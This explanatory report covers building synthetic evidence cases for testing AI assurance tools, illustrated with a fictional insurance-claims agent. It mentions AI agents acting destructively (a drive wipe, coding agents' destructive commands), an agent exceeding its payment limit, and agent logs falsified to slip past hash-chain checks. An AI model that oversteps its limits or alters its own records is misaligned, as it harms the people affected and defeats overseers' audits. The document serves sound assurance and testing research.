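# Synthetic evidence cases for testing AI assurance tools

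## What AI assurance tools check, and why real evidence is hard to get

A synthetic evidence case is a set of records about a fictional AI system, written by researchers to test software that checks such records. The method is part of AI assurance, the work of producing and examining proof that an AI system is safe, lawful or under control. Companies that build or use AI systems keep logs, test reports and signed approvals, and interest is growing in having programs do part of the reading that auditors and regulators now do by hand. People who rely on such a program will want to know how often it misses a defect. They could measure this directly by running it on real records whose defects are already known, but hardly anyone outside the companies concerned has such records, so researchers invent them.

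### Evidence packages, assurance tools and assurance cases

An evidence package is the set of records that someone offers to support a claim about an AI system. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent (a language model that can act through other software) raise customers' credit limits. The package for one increase might contain the agent's log entry, a credit officer's approval, the lending policy in force that day, the model's test report and a digital signature covering all of these. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a machine-readable permit for high-risk systems, describes a larger package that supports a whole decision to deploy. It contains model cards (short descriptions of a model's purpose and measured performance), reports on where the data came from, findings from testers who deliberately attacked the system, security attestations, monitoring plans and legal declarations.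 *Beyond Task Success* (2026) defines a "minimum action-evidence bundle" as the least evidence that can connect one consequential action to the rules that govern it and to a later audit.

An assurance tool is software that checks an evidence package and returns a verdict. A very simple one for the bank would block the release of a new version of the agent whenever the test report is older than the model. Such stale evidence seems to be common. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes teams that write their compliance documents by hand, separately from the training code, so an auditor who asks for proof gets something six months old. The paper proposes generating the records during training, and tries this on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system.

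An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. (In "synthetic evidence case", "case" just means a test item.) Engineers in safety-critical fields have used such arguments for over fifty years, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). In the most common graphical notation, the Goal Structuring Notation, a goal states a claim, a strategy explains how it breaks into smaller claims, and a solution is a piece of evidence at the bottom of the tree. The bank's top goal might be that the agent never raises a limit above €5,000 without human approval. The strategy splits this into two sub-claims: the approval gate blocks any such increase without an officer's sign-off, and every route from the agent to the account system runs through that gate. Test results support the first sub-claim, and a network configuration supports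 the second.

### Four questions a tool may answer

The most mature assurance technology checks integrity, meaning whether anyone has altered the records since the system wrote them. A hash chain gives each log entry a short fingerprint, computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so that changing one entry breaks every later link. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses hash chains for AI agents and anchors the fingerprints on a blockchain, where third parties can verify them without trusting the operator. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log integrity on four levels (no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed) and found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

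A log's integrity also doesn't show that it is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as an explicit non-goal, because the tool protects the events that reach the recorder but cannot guarantee that all of them do. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that signing cannot close this gap as long as the audited party supplies the entries. For example, the bank's agent might have raised only the limits that appear in its log, or it might have raised one more that the software never logged. The log would be identical in both cases, with every signature valid, so no check of that log could distinguish them. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over a log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the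 proof predicts the result for omissions. Contradicting a claim of good behaviour is easier, since it takes only one authenticated forbidden action and a complete log of the permissions granted.

Evidence is sufficient when the records are enough to answer a specific question about a decision. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) starts from an incident reported in December 2025, in which the agent software Antigravity 1.0 wiped a user's D drive. The damage was obvious, but an investigator would still have to establish who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and on what basis. The paper breaks the question into eight properties: the actor, the authority behind the actor, the operation that the agent requested and carried out, the policy that applied, the basis of the decision, the data and resources it touched, the versions of the model and prompt in use, and how strongly the records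 verify each of these. A tool that checks sufficiency scores the evidence package on each property, to avoid treating the presence of a trace or ledger as if its content answered the question. For instance, a valid delegation token may show that the agent had authority without showing what the agent did with it. A verdict that the evidence is sufficient is an overclaim if any required part of the evidence is insufficient.

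A package of evidence can be sufficient even if it shows that the agent failed. For example, if the bank's records establish beyond doubt that no officer approved an increase of €8,000, they are sufficient to show that the agent broke the approval rule.

Tools that check conformity, meaning whether a rule was kept, mostly turn rules into code. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, translate duties from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, into 43 criteria that a program tests as part of the automated process for building and releasing software. The Act asks for "appropriate levels" of qualities such as robustness, and no program can test for appropriateness, so Paul and Nandy derive a threshold from the provider's own documented baseline and a floor set by the state of the art. The threshold makes the judgement explicit but doesn't remove it, because a pass shows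 only that the system met the declared number, which a regulator may still reject. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) lists several other systems from 2026 that check evidence mechanically, and notes that Governance-as-Code was validated on two enterprise deployments. That is real evidence, though it comes from two sites and the developers were judging their own tool. When the evidence package consists of prose, researchers have used language models to check conformity.

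The last thing to check is whether the argument follows from the evidence. Even if every entry in the bank's log is genuine and every logged increase was approved, the assurance case can fail because the tests covered only the mobile app and the top goal covers all channels. Finding such gaps is slow. Yu and colleagues mention an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 supporting documents, and they describe reviewers who resort to commenting on presentation because the argument takes so long to find. Their tool puts established review criteria, written as formal rules, into prompts that ask a language model for a review. They tried four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models found real weaknesses but also invented some, and their comments were often too generic to help,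 so Yu and colleagues keep a human reviewer in the process. All four models are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

The correct verdict on a package can differ for each of these questions, so test designers have to choose the question before they can decide which verdict is correct. For the bank's log with the missing increase, an integrity tool should return "unaltered" and a sufficiency tool should return "insufficient".

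### Why real cases are scarce

Most real evidence packages are private. In *AIReg-Bench*, a test of language models as compliance checkers, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found little or no public technical documentation that providers had written for the AI Act. They suggest confidentiality and legal privilege as the likely reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders also know little about how companies develop, evaluate and deploy the most advanced models, and least about systems that companies use only internally. The report acknowledges that some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

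Courts, unlike researchers, can order disclosure, but even they often do not obtain the material. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) surveys all 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a program for the statistical analysis of DNA. In 21 of them the court declined to compel disclosure. The party asking for access must show why it needs the material, which it cannot do without the material. The code of a similar program, FST, did become available through a court order, and an audit found a design choice, not visible in the published method, that made the program overstate the likelihood of guilt. The figure of 21 in 24 does not carry over directly to AI agents, because they differ from DNA software and source code is only one kind of record. But the paper also finds a problem that does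 carry over. When courts forced disclosure, clear flaws often led to settlements, which leave no ruling on the evidence that a researcher could use as the right answer.

Access to client files would not be enough either, because a controlled test requires someone to change the records and see whether the tool detects the change, which would falsify the client's file. Boston, Hanson and colleagues state in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) that such experiments on client financial documents are not permitted, so they built a set of documents about fictional companies.

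Recorded failures are also rare. Boston and colleagues point out that an auditing agent mostly handles routine cases, while the serious risk comes from a few severe failures. If one package in 500 lacks a required approval, a researcher who wanted 50 examples would need to read about 25,000 packages, because nobody has marked the defective ones. The true number would be higher, since a failure that left no log entry looks like a clean record. Public sources help only partly. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* replayed 714 public pipelines from Data Version Control, a tool that tracks the data and steps behind a model. Such records are real and plentiful, but they cover how people build models, not approvals or audit findings.

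Even when evidence packages are available, experts disagree about which ones are defective. When three legal experts rated each of the AIReg-Bench documents, their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues call too low for strong conclusions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem in an AI system that scores bids for contracts. Bids have no definitive score, so the paper measures how consistently human and AI reviewers agree, although they could agree and both be wrong.

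Experts are also expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and EUR 7,500 for one compliance assessment under the AI Act. At those rates, a hundred labelled cases would take up to 250 working days and cost up to EUR 750,000, with only one opinion on each. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes a collection that would probably be ideal. It would contain complete snapshots of lawful and unlawful AI systems, including their data, weights, code, documentation and logs, and a specialist would label each unlawful one by hand. The cost may explain why this is still only a proposal.

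### The EU timetable

The AI Act should eventually produce many real packages, since it obliges providers of high-risk systems to document them and assess their compliance before sale. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which are products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or their safety components. According to the recitals, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

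Few packages written to these duties exist yet, and no regulator has built up a body of decisions on them. The supply may stay thin for some time after 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Enforcement won't make many packages public either. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for the Act, must publish its decisions on the systems it supervises itself, including their main content and the names of the parties. But it must respect the parties' confidential information and can use material from its investigations only for the purposes of the regulation, so researchers could get the verdicts but mostly not the evidence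 behind them.

### Writing the evidence instead

In the synthetic method, a researcher invents a system and a decision, writes the records that a package about them would contain, and deliberately adds a defect. The researcher also notes down the defect and the verdict that a correct tool should return. The tool sees only the records, and the researcher compares its verdict with the expected one. This avoids having to search for a defective package and then argue over what is wrong with it. Checking the verdict on a missing approval needs no expert, because the researcher removed the approval. The method works less well for questions such as whether a level of robustness is "appropriate", because the researcher has to make the same contestable judgement as everyone else.

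Such a test evaluates the tool. The bank and its agent need not exist, so a verdict of "insufficient" on their records is not a finding about any real bank. This is easy to forget because a good synthetic case looks just like documentation of a real product, with names, dates and test results. *SEAL-DT* (2026), a security framework for digital twins (software models of physical systems), appropriately limits its claims in a related setting. Its evidence comes from simulated runs, and it makes only "internally validated synthetic claims", meaning that the declared models and controls behave as specified under the stated assumptions. According to the paper, stronger claims need calibrated data and integration with real systems.

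Researchers also use synthetic evidence to train models, which carries different risks. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), a study of compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, trains a model on generated assurance cases to find out whether the result would satisfy an outside assessment body. A model trained this way can later be checked against something real, so unrealistic training cases should show up as poor performance. When synthetic cases are the test, no later step exposes their faults unless someone adds one. Marino and colleagues suggest that their document generator could also supply training data, but a tool trained and scored on the same generator's output would owe part of its score to familiarity with that output.

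## What a synthetic evidence case contains and how one is made

A synthetic case has five parts: a scenario, the records, a question, an expected verdict and a manifest. The scenario briefly specifies what happened in the fictional world. In DEMM-Bench, the sufficiency benchmark by Solozobov, it specifies who the agent acts for, which agents act, the tool or resource they act on, the applicable policy, the situation in which the agent decides, the action and the outcome. The designer settles these facts before writing any document, so that every record can be based on them.

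The records are the evidence package itself. They should be in their native format, the one a real system would produce, because a tool that can read only tidy summaries won't be much use to an auditor. The question concerns a single decision and must be narrow enough to have one correct answer. "Do these records establish who authorised this payment?" is about right, while "Is this evidence good?" is too vague. In addition to the expected verdict, DEMM-Bench has a label for each of its eight properties. One of the labels, "structurally unfillable", marks information that the record format has no place for.

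The manifest describes the case for whoever runs or checks the test, and contains an identifier, a random seed, a log of changes and checksums. The seed is the number a generator uses to make its random choices, so the same seed gives the same case. The log lists every field or link that the designer removed or altered after writing the intact version, so a reader can check the expected verdict. Checksums are short values computed from the files' contents, which research groups can compare to confirm that they tested on identical files. A manifest can also contain errors. In the audit-document test by Boston and colleagues, stray system files raised the declared number of documents in a package from 10 to 20, and a monitor reported a gap on every run.

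The tool should receive the records and the question, but nothing else that reveals the expected verdict. A tool with access to the log of changes could return the right verdict without reading the evidence, which would make its score meaningless. Such leaks can easily happen by accident, since a language model will read a file name such as "case17_no_approval" along with the file. The seed can also reveal the answer if the generator is public, because a tool that can run code could use it to regenerate the case and its answer key.

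### An approved insurance payment

In a case invented for this report, Veldmar Insurance uses an AI agent to handle household claims, and on 12 March 2026 the agent approves a payment of 4,200 euros. The tool must determine whether the records are enough to establish what the agent did, on whose authority and under which rules.

```
1  REQUEST
   Claim C-1187: water damage at home on 3 March 2026
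   Claimant requests 4,200 euros and attaches a repair invoice
   Received 12 March 2026, 09:40

2  AGENT IDENTITY
   claims-agent-07, operated by Veldmar Insurance
   Credential K-31, valid 1 January to 31 December 2026

3  DELEGATED AUTHORITY
   From the head of claims to claims-agent-07
   May approve household claims of up to 5,000 euros each
   Valid 1 February to 30 June 2026

4  POLICY
   Claims Payment Policy, version 3.2, in force from 1 February 2026
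   The head of claims may delegate approvals of up to 5,000 euros
   An agent may approve a claim if cover was active on the date of
   damage, an invoice supports the amount, and the amount is within
   the agent's limit

5  TOOL-CALL LOG
   12 March 2026, credential K-31, policy version 3.2
   10:02:11  read claim C-1187         4,200 euros requested
   10:02:14  check cover on 3 March    active
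   10:02:19  read invoice              total 4,200 euros
   10:02:31  approve payment P-5520    4,200 euros, accepted

6  SIGNED MANIFEST
   12 March 2026, 10:02:40
   Model claims-model 2.4, prompt version 18
   SHA-256 fingerprints of records 1 to 5
   Signature of Veldmar's evidence service
```

The eight properties from DEMM-Bench give eight questions about this payment, and each has an answer somewhere in the package.

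| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | Record 2; the credential in record 5 matches |
| On whose authority? | Record 3, with the right to delegate in record 4 |
| What did the claimant request, and what did the agent do? | Records 1 and 5 |
| Which policy applied? | Record 4; record 5 cites the same version |
| On what basis did the agent decide? | The cover and invoice checks in record 5, read against the conditions in record 4 |
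| What data and systems did the agent touch? | Record 5 |
| Which model and prompt were running? | Record 6 |
| How strong is the verification? | The fingerprints and signature in record 6 |

The expected verdict is "sufficient". A conformity tool should also pass the package, because the payment of 4,200 euros is under the limit and all the conditions hold. An integrity tool should pass it too, because nobody has altered a record since the signature.

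Even a package this small needs careful design. The delegated authority starts on the day the policy comes into force. If it had started on 1 January, a strict tool could reasonably reject the delegation because the policy permitting it was not yet in force, and the answer key would be wrong. The package contains the logged result of reading the invoice but not the invoice itself, so the designer has to state in the specification that this is enough. Otherwise, a tool could justifiably return "insufficient". The designer also stipulates that the agent took no action outside the log, an assurance that an auditor at a real insurer would not have.

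The case has its own manifest, separate from record 6, which is part of the fictional evidence that the researcher must give the tool. The researcher keeps the case manifest, which contains the identifier INS-01, an empty change log, the checksums of the six files and the expected verdict. It has no seed because nothing in the case is random. This intact version of the case is the baseline for any defective one. If a designer changes one record and a tool's verdict changes too, the edit is clearly the cause, at least for a tool that always gives the same verdict on the same files.

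### Ways of generating the records

Writing the records by hand gives the designer control over every fact and suits a package of six records, but it scales badly. Six records make 15 pairs that could contradict each other, and 179 records make nearly 16,000, though most of those pairs will share no facts. Specialist documents also need specialist authors, and Marino and colleagues ruled out expert-written documentation for their AI Act benchmark because it was too expensive.

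Filling templates from a seed takes much less work. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested language models on document work in regulated finance, and for four of its six tasks a script wrote the documents without using a language model. The script chose the values first, wrote the document around them and stored the same values as the answer key, so the truth is "the input to the document, not a reading of it". The same seed reproduces the whole set byte for byte. For the insurance case, a script could draw the payment and the limit at random, fill in a template with them and compare them to get the verdict.

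The weakness of templates is that the wording mostly stays the same from case to case, even though the values change. Ahuja modelled the documents on real fund filings and published six of those filings alongside them so that readers could judge the likeness, but acknowledges that the synthetic documents are cleaner. They have no scanning errors and no inconsistencies from different people drafting different sections.

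A template also doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. One of Ahuja's cases asked for the legal category of a client whose figures fell below every statutory threshold, but the key listed the client as meeting them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only by following up an implausible result. The mistake was in the step from figures to verdict, which a person still has to specify; the figures in the document were as intended. In the insurance template, someone who wrote "less than" where the policy allows "up to" would get the wrong verdict for every payment of exactly 5,000 euros.

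Language-model pipelines vary the wording at little cost. Marino and colleagues built one that uses a single inexpensive model to write an overview of a fictional system, then instructions for how it should breach an article, and then the document. Legal reviewers gave the results a median plausibility of 4 out of 5. These pipelines give less control, since the model may ignore an instruction or introduce a defect nobody asked for.

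The more serious problem for evidence packages is that documents can agree with each other without matching the facts they were meant to describe. In *OrgForge*, Flynt (2026) gave a language model short briefs about ten fictional company incidents and had it write five documents on each. In one arm the model wrote each document separately, and in the other it saw the earlier documents while writing the next. Seeing them raised the agreement between documents on names, components and ticket numbers from 0.65 to 0.85 (1 is perfect), but fidelity to the brief barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. The fidelity score also falls when a document leaves out a fact, so 0.54 does not mean that almost half the facts were false. When an early document invented a cause for the incident, however, the later ones repeated it. A reviewer who checked such a package for contradictions could therefore find none,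 even though the package disagreed with its answer key.

Tool-call logs have a similar problem if a language model simulates the software that the agent calls. *SynthTools* (2025) describes a framework that simulates tools this way. It reports that the framework's own validation step judged 94% of the simulated responses correct, but only 57% of the tools got through eight to ten stress tests without an error. In one of the failure modes tested, most errors came from tools whose description did not cover the situation, so the simulator had to make something up. In the insurance case, this would be likely to happen if the cover check had no documented response for a lapsed contract. The framework drops such tools, which is sensible for accuracy but probably makes the remaining set better documented than the software in a typical company.

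Document simulators avoid the consistency problem by modelling the events and deriving the documents from them. OrgForge, Flynt's system, simulates a company day by day. An ordinary program decides who is on call, what breaks and who owns which task, and writes each event to a log. The language model receives these facts and only writes prose around them. The documents scored 0.996 on fidelity. The scores are the developer's own measurements on ten incidents, and OrgForge was scored against its event log while the others were scored against the brief, so the exact gap means little. It is large enough, though, that OrgForge's documents are probably more faithful.

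A simulator can also establish that something did not happen. In OrgForge, a customer writes only when the simulated situation gives them a reason to, so a missing email means that the customer did not write, not that the generator left the email out. Test designers need this for missing approvals, where the question is whether an approval was never given or was given but not recorded.

OrgForge bases its decisions on structured fields that the model fills in, not on the accompanying prose. If the model writes a favourable review but sets the field to "changes requested", the simulation requests changes. This keeps the event log consistent, but the package now contains a contradiction that nobody planted or recorded. An assurance test would need to account for this, because a tool that correctly flagged the contradiction would lose marks.

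The same seed produces identical main events each time, but daily activities can vary and the prose is always new. Flynt concludes that test questions should depend only on the main events. Publishing the finished files also seems wise, since otherwise two tools will be tested on differently worded evidence.

Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, built a simulator for company audits around a graph of about 250 variables and 1,000 dependencies. For example, a company's industry determines the ranges from which the generator draws its revenue and payroll-to-revenue ratio. The generator multiplies the two to get the payroll, and every document that mentions payroll uses that number. If the generator produces an impossible state, such as a negative month-end balance, it can draw again.

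Some of the ranges come from statistics on real, confidential audits, because auditors could not always tell whether a detail was realistic, such as the share of raw material that a mid-sized manufacturer wastes, without looking at confidential files. To protect those files, Huang and colleagues added random noise to the statistics under a rule called differential privacy, which limits how much any one audit can influence what they publish. Adding or removing one audit changes the probability of any possible published result by at most a factor of e^3.65, or about 38, plus an allowance of 1 in 100,000. This worst-case bound is fairly loose, but it is a formal guarantee, which deleting the names from a file would not provide.

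Auditors spent over 1,100 hours, or about an hour per file, on the simulator's six fictional companies, which average 179 files each. This includes preparing reference answers and scoring guides. A seventh company from the same graph should take much less time.

Designers can also start from public incident reports. Solozobov's *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) reconstructs three cases in which coding agents issued destructive commands, and separates what the public record establishes from its own inferences. The events are real, but the original records are rarely public, so the designer still has to write most of the evidence package.

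| Method | Cost | Control over facts | Variety | Consistency between documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | High for every case | Full | Depends on the authors | Good in small packages |
| Templates with a seed | Low once the template exists | Full | Low | High |
| Language-model pipeline | Low | Weak | High | Poor without an outside check |
| Document simulator | High to build, low for further cases | High for events, weaker for prose | High | High |
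| Public incident reports | Moderate | Limited by the reports | Few incidents | Depends on how the designer fills the gaps |

For packages like the insurance one, a combination of templates and a language model is probably best. Templates can produce the log, the authority and the manifest, where exact values matter and real records are repetitive. A language model can write the claimant's request from fixed facts, but someone would still have to check the finished text against those facts.

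### One decision in several formats

Agent platforms record the same kind of event very differently. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) describes six platforms. Anthropic's Claude models record tool calls inside the message history, so an investigator must search the conversation for them. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, writes a separate typed entry for each step by default, though an operator can switch this off. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software, produces individual messages that someone must gather across a whole session.

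DEMM-Bench presents one general decision structure in eight formats, with the same set of planted defects in each. If every case used one format, a good score might reflect familiarity with that format rather than skill at judging evidence. The benchmark also reports results by format, because a random split of the cases would let a tool do well by learning a format's quirks.

The expected verdict may have to change with the format of the evidence. A signed delegation token has an obvious place for Veldmar's 5,000-euro limit, but perhaps none for the result of the cover check. If the package consisted only of such tokens, the basis of the decision would be missing even though the designer removed nothing, and "sufficient" would no longer be the correct verdict.

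Most tools cannot read eight formats, so designers add an adapter, a program that translates native records into a common form. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* requires an adapter to declare which native records supply which kind of evidence, how identifiers correspond, and which properties the format can fill. The adapter should translate the records without evaluating them. DEMM-Bench's adapters also record whether a property is absent because the format has no place for it or because the test removed it. This helps the designer, but the second reason is part of the answer key and has to be removed before the tool receives the translation.

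An adapter can make good evidence look bad. Suppose Veldmar's signing service recorded universal time, which in March is an hour behind the local time in its log. An adapter that drops the time zone would date the signature to 09:02, an hour before the payment it covers, and a careful tool would report a falsified record. In the Decision Evidence Maturity Model, a format without an adapter gets the verdict "unsupported", and the software then marks every property as unfillable. Anyone who looks only at those labels would blame the evidence for a gap in the software. Ahuja measured a fault of this kind in a study that checked whether passages quoted by models occurred in the source. The study at first compared the passages with a converted copy of each filing, and conversion errors accounted for 20% of the apparent citation failures.

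Adapters can also hide defects. If the designer deletes the policy version from a case, an adapter might fill the empty field with the current version number. The tool would then lose marks for missing a gap that was not in its input. Translation also causes a problem for signatures, which cover the exact bytes of the original record and cannot be verified against the translated copy. Someone has to check the signature before translation, and the tool then relies on the adapter's note that the check succeeded.

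The size of these effects in practice is hard to judge. Solozobov ran the same reconstruction program on one sample record from each of the six platforms, and it fully recovered three to six of seven properties (42.9% to 85.7%) per sample. The agent's reasoning was the only gap common to all formats. One person classified the results, and the samples were examples that came with the program to demonstrate its adapters. The differences could come from the platforms, the way an operator had configured them, or the adapters, and the study cannot separate these causes.

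A designer can separate some of them by keeping both versions of every case, as DEMM-Bench does, and using the native records to test the adapter and the translated ones to test the tool. Running the intact baseline through every adapter before planting any defects also helps. If Veldmar's six records are rated "insufficient" in only one format, the designer knows to check that format and its adapter before scoring any tool on the defective versions.

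## Planting gaps, contradictions and tampering in a case

To make a defective case, a designer copies an intact package, changes something in the copy and records the change in the case manifest. Software engineers have long checked their own tests similarly. In fault seeding, they put known bugs into a program and count how many the testing finds. Mutation testing automates this with a tool that makes many copies of a program, each with one small change (such as "less than" to "less than or equal to"), and runs the test suite on every copy. If a changed copy passes all the tests, the suite is probably not checking something it should. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, traces the method to work by Hamlet and by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward in the late 1970s.

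*A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) gives two assumptions that justify testing with such small changes: competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, and tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones (the coupling effect). *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) calls the coupling effect a foundational assumption and tests it against real software faults. Neither assumption automatically holds for evidence packages. The competent programmer resembles someone who forgets to file an approval, but not someone who falsifies a log to hide a payment.

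Synthetic evidence cases most closely resemble tests that plant defects in the material a tool checks. Hill describes MASC, which planted 20,303 misuses of cryptography in Android apps and server software and ran nine commercial and academic detectors on them. This exposed 19 undocumented flaws in the detectors. A 2026 study by Delcourt and colleagues planted 547 defects in software design diagrams and asked language models to review them. Across six combinations of model and prompt, the models found 82.4% of the defects.

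### Five defects in the insurance payment

In the intact Veldmar package, an agent with a limit of 5,000 euros approves a claim for 4,200 euros, and a signed manifest holds the fingerprints of the other five records. Each version below starts from a fresh copy of that package.

To plant a gap, the designer deletes the line in record 3 that sets the agent's limit, then generates new fingerprints and signs the package. The records no longer show that the agent could approve 4,200 euros. The deletion has to come before the signing, because otherwise record 3 would have the wrong fingerprint and the case would also test integrity. The designer also has to check that no other record supplies the missing fact. For example, if they deleted the policy version from the log, a tool could still work out from record 4 which policy was in force on 12 March, and "sufficient" would be a defensible verdict.

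To plant a contradiction, the designer changes one line of the log before signing, so that it shows the agent reading a request for 2,400 euros when the request itself is still for 4,200. The package then contains two values for the same fact and nothing to settle which is right. Lowering the invoice total instead would create a policy breach, because the log would show the agent paying more than the invoice supports.

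To test whether a tool detects alteration after signing, the designer changes the limit in record 3 of the signed package from 5,000 to 4,500 euros and leaves the manifest unchanged. The payment is still within the limit and the policy still permits the delegation, so only the fingerprint reveals the change. In a harder version, the designer would also replace the fingerprint and sign the package with a different key. Everything inside the package would then match, and a tool could detect the change only with outside information about which key belongs to Veldmar.

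A signature cannot reveal a different defect, falsification before signing. In the *Hearsay* experiment described earlier, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's own software leave one of the model's replies out of its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and all 28 falsifications got past a hash chain. In the insurance package, a designer could imitate this by deleting one tool call before signing, but would also have to supply a second record of the agent's actions, such as the bank's list of outgoing payments. Without a second record, the only fair answer to the case is "cannot tell".

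**Authentic evidence that is out of date or irrelevant.** The designer replaces record 3 with a genuine delegation from the head of claims that ran from 1 August 2025 to 31 January 2026 and expired nearly six weeks before the payment. A current delegation for motor claims would also be authentic but irrelevant. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) tests for this kind of defect in agents that cite documents. Its test conditions include outdated versions, revoked access and conflicting sources. The environment logs which version it served at each retrieval, so the researchers know whether a citation was stale.

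The expected verdict for the expired delegation is "insufficient". A designer could easily write "breach" by mistake, but the head of claims may have renewed the delegation without anyone putting the renewal into the package. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) states the general rule that a missing record does not show that the event didn't happen. A designer who wants a breach has to add a register of delegations, stipulate that it is complete, and leave the renewal out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies the same rule to an invented email agent that needs a person's approval for each message. The server that stores the approvals has lost an hour of its log, so the correct verdict for an email sent in that hour is "undecidable", and the auditor should report the lost log as a separate finding.

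**Authentic evidence of a breach.** The designer raises the amount to 6,200 euros in all four places it appears in the request and log, and then signs. The records are consistent and nobody has tampered with them. They show that the agent exceeded its limit by 1,200 euros.

The table below gives the verdicts that three kinds of tool should return if they work properly. The signature checker recomputes the fingerprints and verifies the signature. The checklist checks whether all six types of record are present. The property-by-property scorer looks for answers to the eight questions from DEMM-Bench, and its verdict covers only sufficiency.

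| Version | Signature checker | Checklist | Property-by-property scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Valid | Complete | Sufficient |
| Limit removed before signing | Valid | Complete | Insufficient: authority |
| Two values for the amount requested | Valid | Complete | Insufficient: requested operation in conflict |
| Limit altered after signing | Altered | Complete | Insufficient: verification |
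| Expired delegation | Valid | Complete | Insufficient: authority |
| Payment above the limit | Valid | Complete | Sufficient |

The checklist correctly returns "complete" all six times. A person who reads "complete" as "sufficient" makes the mistake that *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* calls the container fallacy. None of the three tools catches that the payment of 6,200 exceeds the limit of 5,000, because that takes a conformity tool, which would compare the two amounts.

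These defects are all in the records, but an assurance case can also have defects in its argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as incorrect assumptions and unforeseen interactions between systems. A designer would have to plant these in the claims and strategies of the case.

### Why a breach and a falsified record need different verdicts

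If a test accepts only "pass" and "fail" as answers, the altered package and the payment above the limit both count as "fail". On a test with 20 cases of each kind, a tool that reported tampering in all 40 would score 100%, although half its reports would wrongly accuse someone at Veldmar of falsifying evidence.

The two findings also call for different responses. After a breach, Veldmar can rely on its records and has to find out why the system let the payment through. After tampering, it cannot rely on the altered record, so an investigator has to use another source to establish what happened, and also find out who made the change. Any conformity verdict on the altered package is unreliable too. If someone edits the log so that a payment of 6,200 euros reads 4,200, a conformity tool will find that the agent kept to its limit.

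Assay, a tool that bundles the records of an agent's actions into signed packs, distinguishes failure to meet standards from tampering. It returns 0 when the evidence is authentic and meets the declared standards, 1 when the evidence is authentic but fails them (an "honest fail"), and 2 when someone has altered the pack since it was signed. It checks integrity first and gives no verdict on the standards if that check fails. In one demonstration, an agent's operator switches to a weaker model and removes a safety check, and Assay returns 1. In another, one character in the records is changed, and it returns 2. The developer argues that a signed record of a failure is more useful to an auditor than a vague pass. A company that gets the same result for an honest failure as for a falsified log also has less reason to keep honest logs.

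According to its developer, Assay caught all 16 tampering attacks in its own test suite, but the test is small and the developer has an interest in the result. The developer also says that a valid signature doesn't show that the signer was entitled to sign, and that someone could still fabricate a whole run at the basic security level.

Tools give contradictory records different verdicts. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* checks for contradictions before it computes anything else and returns "measurement invalid" if it finds one. DEMM-Bench labels the property "conflicting" and the case insufficient. Both verdicts are sensible, but a test that expects one will penalize a tool that returns the other, so the test designer has to publish the list of verdicts and what each one means.

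*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sketches a test that would score tools on these distinctions. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole records and re-sign the shortened log. They would count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable", and cases where the tool wrongly reported a violation. The test has not been run.

### Difficulty levels and matched pairs

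A useful way to grade defects by difficulty is to count the records a tool has to compare to find them. If the delegation is missing, the tool only needs a list of the record types. If the delegation is missing its limit, the tool has to read that record, and if the delegation has expired, it has to compare the dates in one record with the date in another. Results should be reported by level, because a tool that finds every missing file but no expired delegation could still get a respectable average. Hill notes that Delcourt and colleagues warn that easy defects inflate the total in their own test.

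The size of an edit may not be a good measure of how hard it is to detect. Dai and colleagues had five agent programs carry out 14 coding tasks, then made one change in a copy of each log. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, changing a failing test to a passing one), or added an event that never happened. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed between 44% and 53% of the changes, whether they were among the smallest or the largest.

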